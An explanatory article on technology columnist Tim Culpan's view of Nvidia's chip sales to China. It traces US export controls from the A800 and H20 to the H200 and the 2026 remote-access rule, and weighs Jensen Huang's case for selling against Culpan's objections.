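# Tim Culpan on Nvidia's China business and its chips for the Chinese market

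## Tim Culpan, Nvidia's chips for China and the US rules

Tim Culpan is a technology columnist in Taipei who writes about the companies that design and build AI hardware. He was a reporter at Bloomberg News from 2006 to 2016 and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion from 2016 to 2024, and he now publishes a newsletter, Culpium, and a podcast, Supply Chained. Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast company that interviewed him around June 2026, says he has spent 25 years in Taiwan. He told its host that he was about to attend his 26th Computex, Taiwan's big computer trade show.

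Nvidia is the American company whose graphics processing units, or GPUs, most AI developers use to train and run their models. A GPU does many calculations at once, which made it useful first for video game graphics and later for AI. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which GPUs Nvidia may sell in China, out of concern that they would strengthen China's military and its AI industry. The restrictions are export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies them. At first, BIS set a numerical limit, Nvidia designed a chip just under it, and BIS changed the limit. In 2025 the White House began bargaining over individual chips and asking for a share of the revenue.

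Culpan's position on the US rules for Nvidia's chip sales to China is known from only one column, Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, of December 2025. It discusses the H200, a full-strength GPU that President Donald Trump had just agreed to let Chinese customers buy. Nothing by Culpan on the A800, H800 or H20, the three weaker chips Nvidia made for China, has turned up from his Bloomberg years or from Culpium. Culpan (2025) subtitled a February piece on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with the remark that chip curbs were "less relevant than people think", but that is weak evidence of his view of the H20. The H200 column doesn't establish his view either, because someone could consistently object to selling the H200 but accept sales of the H20, which has less than a sixth of its computing power.

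### The first limits and the slower links

The dispute began in late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell Chinese customers the A100, then its main chip for AI data centres, or the upcoming H100. Fortune (2023) put the sales immediately at risk at $400 million a quarter. China supplied more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023), and Nvidia warned in its annual report that the new requirements might push Chinese customers towards other suppliers, some of them Chinese. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has made a similar argument ever since.

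BIS published the general rule on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Under the rule, a GPU needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was 4,800 for computing power, calculated as the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

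The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 multiplied by 16 is 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore slightly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second, which made the limits easy for Nvidia to avoid. Nvidia left the processor unchanged, cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 and called that version the H800.

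The link limit made some sense. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so developers spread the training over hundreds or thousands of them, and the chips have to exchange partial results at every step. Slow links leave expensive processors idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data, and Chinese engineers had good reason to learn how. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the day, on 2,048 H800s.

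### October 2023 and the H20

By then BIS had already closed the gap. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and made computing power, measured as "total processing performance", the main criterion. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed an export licence, however slow its links, and BIS would normally refuse licences for China. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

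BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split one big processor into several small ones and sold them in bulk. The density measure also extended the rules to chips with lower total processing performance: those scoring at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and those scoring at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

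The table gives peak figures for the server versions of the six chips. Nvidia often advertises computing power at double these rates, assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The US rule and the table both exclude this doubling.

| Chip | Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance |
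|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 15,824 |

The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower band starts. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 with much of it switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, just under the relevant threshold of 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode of August 2025, the chip-policy researcher Lennart Heim introduced the H20 as a chip that Nvidia designed in response to the controls.

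Less than a month after BIS tightened the rule, Taipei Times (2023) cited a report from the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis that new Nvidia chips for China were on the way. The same article quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the contest "not funny at all, and even a bit sad" for the companies involved.

The table also shows that the 2023 formula left out memory speed and link speed. The H20 has far less computing power than the H100, but its memory is faster and its links are just as fast. That matters because the two main jobs in AI strain different parts of a chip. Training is limited mostly by computing power. When a finished model answers a question, it produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory.

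Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves one user. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it needs at least 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds per token and can generate about 57 tokens per second. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can generate about 48. Serving many users at once shifts the advantage back towards the H100, because each read of memory is then used for many calculations. Still, the H20 is rather good at generating tokens, which AI companies were doing more and more of, even though it is weak by the official measure.

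### The H20 reversals of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 7 percent in late trading. The final charge for the quarter was lower, at $4.5 billion, according to Value the Markets' *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war*.

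Chinese buyers had expected this. Thorbecke (2025), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist who covers Asian technology, wrote that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly stockpiled orders in the first three months of the year. Culpan had left Bloomberg the year before. Thorbecke complained that Washington was mixing up a chip dispute with a tariff dispute, and that Nvidia's chips were becoming the biggest concession Trump had left to offer.

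Three months later the administration changed its mind, and on 14 July Nvidia announced in a blog post that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Nvidia still had to apply for them, and BIS issued the first only in August, although Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, reported the approval as already granted.

In *Back to the Future*, analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group interpreted the July decision to grant H20 licences as an attempt to return to the "sliding scale" approach that preceded the Biden-era controls. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as the technology improves, so China stays a roughly constant distance behind. The Biden-era controls kept the limit fixed while American chips improved, so the gap between what Americans and Chinese could buy grew every year. The analysts doubted that the return would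 work, because Beijing had since committed itself to doing without American chips.

The August licences let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell their China chips in exchange for giving the US government 15 percent of the revenue. In the view of Fortune (2025), this arrangement turned export controls into something like a bargaining tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was openly pleased with it and asked on television why the government should not extend the model to other industries.

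The payment's legal basis was very odd. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and on 27 August Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits. Nvidia ended up with little revenue to share, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

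### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200, which was not made specifically for China, has the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory. Its total processing performance is 6.7 times that of the H20, consistent with the "more than six times" in *The Nvidia way*. That magazine article also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion in extra yearly revenue for Nvidia. Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, or the Rubin chips due to follow it. Even so, the decision offered China processors at least a generation ahead of its own best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). Culpan wrote his column in response and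 called the decision a mistake.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. It left the 2023 limits in place, so the H200 still needs a licence. What changed was the way BIS judges the application. For chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of refusal. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, fits with room to spare. Blackwell's B200, at about 36,000, does not come close. Licences carry conditions:

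- Nvidia must certify that American customers can get the chip, and that making it for China will not delay their orders or use up factory capacity they need.
- Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments of the same chip to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, keep unauthorised users out, and not put the chips to military use.

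The first two conditions address a worry that CSIS's *Export Controls* describes, that every H200 Nvidia makes for China may displace an equal or better chip for an American buyer. The testing condition also lets the government tax the chips, because they become imports when they come from Taiwan to an American laboratory. On 14 January Trump set a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips, with exemptions for those that stay in American data centres. Collecting the government's share through an import tariff avoids the constitutional problem with the H20 deal.

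BIS then approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Each Chinese company can reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). However, the House records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", and in July the head of BIS told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

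### The rules in December 2026

All of these rules governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company can still rent time on Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and log in from Shenzhen. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), which China Money Network carried in early November. According to the same article, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of using high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

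The newest rule targets that practice. BIS released it on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is a little strange because BIS is the agency in charge. According to a detailed reading by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

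"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, added up across all the chips such customers use at one site or at several linked ones. Each H200 counts for 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H200s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 total 32.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. The control still applies after the chips are sold, so a data centre that later takes on Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence for the change.

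The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that sellers there pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. The rule gives foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, fewer ways to show that a chip from an unvetted designer falls outside the controls. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", so those claims may end up in court.

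As of early December 2026, Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China, while approved buyers can still get the H200 under licence, with the 25 percent charge. The US rules on the H200 are as permissive as they were in January, but Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping Hopper, the chip's product line, to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The rental route is narrowing too. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

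Washington made part of this shift while Huang was briefly out as chief executive. He is back in the job, but in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect no return to the old policy and point to two more bills in Congress. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would put controls on rented computing power into law. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

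## The case for selling, as Huang makes it and Culpan rebuilds it

In Taipei on 21 May 2025, during the Computex trade show, Jensen Huang told reporters that the US export controls had been "a failure". *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports his argument that China's chip companies were already talented and determined, and that the controls had given them extra energy and government support. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent when Joe Biden took office to 50 percent. He also said that half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and that they would use Chinese chips if they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's.

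In his Culpium column on the H200, Culpan wrote that he was in the room when Huang made this argument, telling a journalist why restricting sales to China was a mistake. Culpan didn't name the occasion, though Computex is a reasonable guess.

The market-share figures are Huang's own, and they changed fast. By October he was saying that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). US controls can't explain all of that later drop, because by then Beijing was discouraging purchases too.

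### Huang in Washington and Beijing

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025 and then left for his third trip to China that year, according to Rhodium Group. Four days after the meeting, Nvidia announced that it had been assured of H20 licences. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* recounts that in Beijing Huang discussed supply chains and exchanges between the two countries' AI industries with Ren Hongbin, who chairs China's trade promotion council. Huang told reporters there that Nvidia was doing its best to serve the Chinese market, and he praised Chinese open-source AI. In Washington he had instead stressed American leadership, saying in remarks published on Nvidia's blog that he wanted all civilian AI models to work best on American technology.

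When reporters in Beijing asked Huang whether he had swayed Trump, he answered, "I don't think I changed his mind," and added that his job was to inform the president about technology (Catterall, 2025, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'doing our best' to serve China*). He said the H20 decision lay with the two governments and their trade talks. Newsday (2025) quoted him as saying that companies like his could only "influence them, inform them, do our best to provide them with facts".

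That description understates what Huang had been doing. According to Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*, Tripp Mickle of the New York Times reported that Huang had lobbied for months, ending with a private pitch to Trump about jobs, American dominance in technology and Trump's own legacy. Rhodium Group said Nvidia had gone from "chief target" to "chief influencer" of the controls.

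Culpan agreed with that view in December. He wrote that Huang was "starting to look like the new Elon" and that his access to the president had clearly had an effect. Culpan didn't develop the comparison, but Elon Musk had been one of Trump's closest advisers in early 2025. He also noted how widely Huang had repeated his argument, from a CSIS forum to a two-and-a-half-hour conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan. The timing of the July meeting fits Culpan's reading but doesn't prove it, because Trump was also bargaining with Beijing at the time.

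Trump and Huang were still close in late 2026. During Huang's 11-day absence as chief executive, Trump phoned him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). During Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Trump posted that the investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Yet the administration had tightened the chip rules only weeks earlier, so Huang's access to Trump has limits.

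The senators wanted to know about chip smuggling and about Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he hadn't believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. But he conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) points out that he had spent years expressing certainty that this wasn't happening. That is an awkward mistake for someone who describes his role as giving governments the facts.

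His case for selling hardly changed. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee that the world's AI should run on American technology, that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government set. Under questioning he added that older generations of chips should compete abroad if the government allowed it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

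### Taking revenue from Chinese chipmakers

A steel-man argument is the strongest version of a view one rejects, built to test it. Culpan borrowed the idea from Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and had done the same for the US government's stake in Intel. Culpan said he leaned heavily on Huang's words, kept what he thought was the best of the logic and added to it, so his version differs in places from Huang's own position.

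Culpium's version starts with how Chinese industry works. Xi Jinping and the Communist Party set the direction and hand out money, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that compete with one another and want the best tools they can get. Without Nvidia, they buy from local suppliers such as Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX. The chips are worse, but every Chinese competitor has the same problem. The suppliers and SMIC, China's largest foundry, spend the revenue on research and factories and slowly catch up. If Nvidia can sell in China, it takes those orders away from the local suppliers, along with "the financial oxygen" the orders provide.

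Huang makes much the same argument. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

This works only if Chinese chipmakers are held back by a shortage of sales revenue. If the obstacle is manufacturing equipment they can't import, or if the state makes up for lost orders, Nvidia can take their customers without slowing them much. Beijing also has to let companies buy from Nvidia, and those companies have to buy Nvidia's chips instead of Chinese ones. Companies short of computing power might buy both.

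The likely size of the sales matters too. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, while Bloomberg Intelligence expected the H200 decision to bring Nvidia $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If both figures are annual, Nvidia would have met between a fifth and three-eighths of the demand, leaving most of it open to Huawei.

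The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised another difficulty when he interviewed Huang in April 2026. Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, but also that China would manage perfectly well without them. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang replied that people who lack a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The bigger Nvidia's advantage, the more orders it takes away from Huawei, but also the more computing power China gains from each purchase.

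Huang responded that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program. He argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has spare electricity. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C had a third to a half of the H200's performance, Huang answered that the Chinese "use twice as many". That assumes Huawei and its suppliers can make enough chips, which Patel doubted.

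Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further than Culpan's steel-man. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the United States is creating the rival it fears, and that controls on computing can't work unless they spread to more and more of the digital economy. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a good example of that spread. But Mueller also mentions the $47 billion chip fund that China launched in May 2024, and a government with that much to spend can replace a lot of missing orders.

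### CUDA as leverage

CUDA is the software platform developers use to write programs for Nvidia's GPUs. Moving an AI system from CUDA to another company's chips takes work and loses much of the efficiency. In Culpan's steel-man, this gives Washington power, because once China's AI industry has built its systems on CUDA, the US government can threaten to take it away, and the threat alone might make Beijing more cooperative.

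The threat works only if a cutoff would hurt China, and it's not obvious how much it would. GPUs already in Chinese data centres would keep running their installed software, so Washington would be withholding only new chips, updates and support. Washington would also have to be willing to follow through, but then Nvidia would lose its Chinese sales and the customers would go to Huawei, which selling was supposed to prevent. So the leverage is most valuable if Washington never uses it. By the time Culpan wrote, Washington had already cut China off from Nvidia chips three times.

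Huang's argument about CUDA is probably better, because it doesn't require Washington to threaten anyone. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run, and Huang told Patel that these now run best on Nvidia's chips. If Chinese developers tune their models for Huawei's chips instead, buyers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will have a reason to choose Huawei too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

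Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in. Huang replied that switching chips takes a lot of work, whereas a driver can change car brands in a day. He is probably right about small developers. His argument is weaker for the giants in Culpan's example, which can afford the engineers to make the switch. Tencent has announced that it has fully adapted its infrastructure to Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is 'nanoseconds behind' the US in chipmaking*.

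Huang also likes to compare AI chips with 5G, where he says the United States mistakenly ceded leadership to China. The comparison is loose, because the big American makers of mobile-network equipment gave up that business years before Washington restricted sales to Huawei. By 2011, Lucent had merged with a European company and Motorola had sold its network business to another.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes a narrower claim about the software. He expects China's chip production to grow whatever Washington does, so his case doesn't depend on Nvidia's sales weakening Huawei. He argues that the sales can delay the point at which Chinese chips, software and models are designed to work closely together, and he thinks a delay of a few years could be worthwhile. He also sees a serious objection, which applies to Huang's argument too: every H20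 that serves a customer in China frees a comparable Huawei chip for export.

### Money for the United States

Culpan's steel-man ends with the argument that if Chinese companies are going to spend billions of dollars a year on chips, the money might as well go to an American company, where it would benefit the economy and the taxpayer and reduce the trade deficit. Huang had told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry".

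The gain is real only if the sales are additional. Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, and TechInsights noted that Chinese orders would compete directly with those of existing customers. A chip that Nvidia would otherwise have sold in Texas brings in little new money when it goes to Shenzhen. The shortage might also let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the government's 25 percent, so that Chinese buyers would pay it. The sales help the trade deficit less than they appear to, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a chip that passes through the United States on its way to China widens the deficit with Taiwan while narrowing the one with China.

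H200 sales to China have so far brought Nvidia little revenue. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, EconoTimes reports. Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

### The cost to American security

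Culpan based his steel-man on the benefits of selling. A complete case must also show that the chips would do little harm in Chinese hands, as Huang and others have tried to do.

Huang told Patel that China already has all the computing power it needs for anything Americans fear. He said the United States should stay ahead by keeping the newest chips for itself, and that "nobody is advocating all or nothing". Patel replied that there is no threshold, because any extra computing power helps to train a better model or run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security holes that the company first gave it to American firms so they could patch their software. Patel asked whether Huang acknowledged a potential downside to selling. Huang responded by describing the harm of giving up the Chinese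 market, and said that dialogue with China was the way to prevent misuse.

Leicht takes the downside more seriously and limits it by choosing which chip to sell. The H20 is good at inference, which means running a finished model, but a country that can import only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model with them. Washington had told Beijing that it was targeting frontier AI and not Chinese growth. Banning inference chips would contradict that, and Leicht worries that China might respond with sabotage, tighter controls on raw materials or even an earlier move against Taiwan. He concedes that inference chips also help to improve models, and that H20s could free smuggled training chips for training. He ends up unsure whether exporting them is a good idea. His argument doesn't cover the H200, which is a training chip.

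*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a February 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the case for selling depend on timing. It takes up a question that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had posed in Foreign Affairs about whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at every mental task, or level off. If superintelligence is close, a delay of a few years could give the United States a lasting advantage, and strict controls make sense. If it isn't, the controls mostly hand a huge market to Chinese chipmakers. The commentary supported selling because AI progress seemed to have stalled, but it hadn't. Patel and Huang were arguing about Mythos less than two months later, and on Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning, faster progress is a reason to tighten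 the controls.

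## Why Culpan thinks selling is a mistake, and what the evidence shows

In his Culpium column, Culpan called Nvidia's chips "powerful digital weapons" and thought Washington was wrong to let China have them. He mostly argued against the strongest commercial case for selling, which he had laid out himself, and didn't develop the security argument. He objected that Beijing will replace Nvidia as soon as it can, and that Chinese companies will use Nvidia's chips to design and make their own. He also argued that China set out to make its own chips long before any American ban, so the bans can't be what drives that effort. He was writing before Beijing had decided what to do about the H200, so 2026 is a reasonable test of at least the first objection.

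### Whether Nvidia could keep the Chinese market

Culpan wrote that in 25 years he had never seen a foreign company establish "an unassailable position" in China. In his account, local companies work hard to replace a foreign rival, and Beijing helps push it out once they can fill the gap. He mentioned cars, pharmaceuticals and technology but no particular companies. This is too strong as a universal claim. Microsoft's Windows has run most Chinese PCs for decades, despite several government campaigns to replace it, and by Huang's count Nvidia held 95 percent of its market before Washington stepped in.

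Beijing's treatment of the H20 fits Culpan's pattern better. On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia announced the chip's return, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied they existed. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary by Georgetown University student analysts Wang and Delach, judges that the accusation did enough damage to keep the chip out of critical infrastructure. Officials also pressed companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but about $50 million in the quarter to October, when it again had some US licences.

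Beijing kept changing its position on the H200. Early in 2026 it authorised 400,000 of the chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, while considering whether to make buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with each order, according to Wang and Delach. Nvidia resumed making the H200, PC Gamer reported. Yet in May, a week after Huang joined Trump's state visit to China, the company still couldn't say whether it would sell any there, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

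The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's state planning agency must approve every purchase, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there pending approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

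Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose from a tiny amount in the previous quarter but remained small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, which is a guess, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 of them, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile is probably still unsold.

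Nvidia then stopped the shipments. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are an obvious explanation, but the announcement also came within days of Huang's resignation and the new US rules, and on the same day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle reported. The halt therefore doesn't clearly confirm Culpan's prediction.

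The rest of the record mostly supports Culpan, except that he expected Beijing to remove foreign suppliers once local ones could fill the gap, and they can't yet. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a list price of more than $35 billion. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). So private companies in China still have a strong demand for Nvidia's chips, as assumed in the steel-man. Beijing is holding them back earlier than Culpan's pattern implies, and doing some harm to its own AI industry.

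Washington gave Beijing part of its motive. Wang and Delach describe the sudden H20 ban of April 2025 as the clearest proof, for Chinese sceptics, that the United States can withdraw access whenever it likes. An Economic Daily commentary argued that temporarily loosening the rules couldn't repair the lost trust. Beijing might have been less wary of a supplier whose government had never cut anyone off. Culpan would disagree, and China's long record of industrial policy supports him, but the events of 2025 and 2026 don't show which explanation is right.

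Huang would like a permanent position for Nvidia in China, but a weaker case for selling, such as Leicht's, requires only that sales delay Chinese alternatives by a few years. That could happen even if Nvidia eventually lost the market. To refute this case, Culpan would have to show that Chinese companies replace foreign suppliers just as fast when they can buy from them freely. The best evidence against him would be ByteDance choosing Nvidia for its next data centre even though a Huawei chip matched the H200 and there were no import restrictions on either side.

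### Using Nvidia's chips to make chips

Culpan's second objection is that China would use Nvidia's chips against the company. He pointed out that Nvidia advertises its GPUs as tools for designing and manufacturing semiconductors, and quoted its website on cuLitho, a software library for computational lithography.

Chipmakers use lithography to print circuits onto silicon wafers. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Because the circuit's features are now smaller than the wavelength of the light, the light spreads as it passes the mask and blurs the image, which rounds corners and shortens lines. Engineers compensate by deliberately distorting the mask's pattern, adding notches and bars so that the blurred image has the right shape. Computational lithography calculates those distortions. The software simulates how the light and the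 coating will behave, compares the result with the intended circuit, adjusts the mask and repeats, over billions of shapes.

This matters more to Chinese chipmakers than to most. The narrowest repeating line a machine can print in one exposure is about *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and *k* cannot physically go below 0.25. The best machines China can buy use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, and could in theory reach about 10 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC therefore prints its finest layers in several passes, each with its own mask, and each mask needs its own calculation.

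But the calculation doesn't take many GPUs. When Nvidia launched cuLitho in March 2023, it estimated that 500 of its H100 servers could do the work of the 40,000 conventional servers TSMC used for this job. Each server has eight GPUs, so the world's largest foundry would need 4,000. ByteDance alone received more than twice as many H200s in the summer of 2026. China had far more than 4,000 suitable Nvidia GPUs before Trump allowed any H200 sales. A foundry without them can run the same kind of calculation on ordinary processors, though this is slower and costs more. Refusing to sell the H200 would therefore hardly affect how fast SMIC makes its masks.

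The main constraints on Chinese AI chips have been equipment and memory. Multiple lithography passes add cost and defects, and SMIC can't make up for missing machines with more computation. AI processors also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China's memory makers have struggled to produce and which Washington restricted in December 2024. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in a low number because it made the controls look good. But nobody in that debate blamed Huawei's output on a shortage of GPUs for designing chips.

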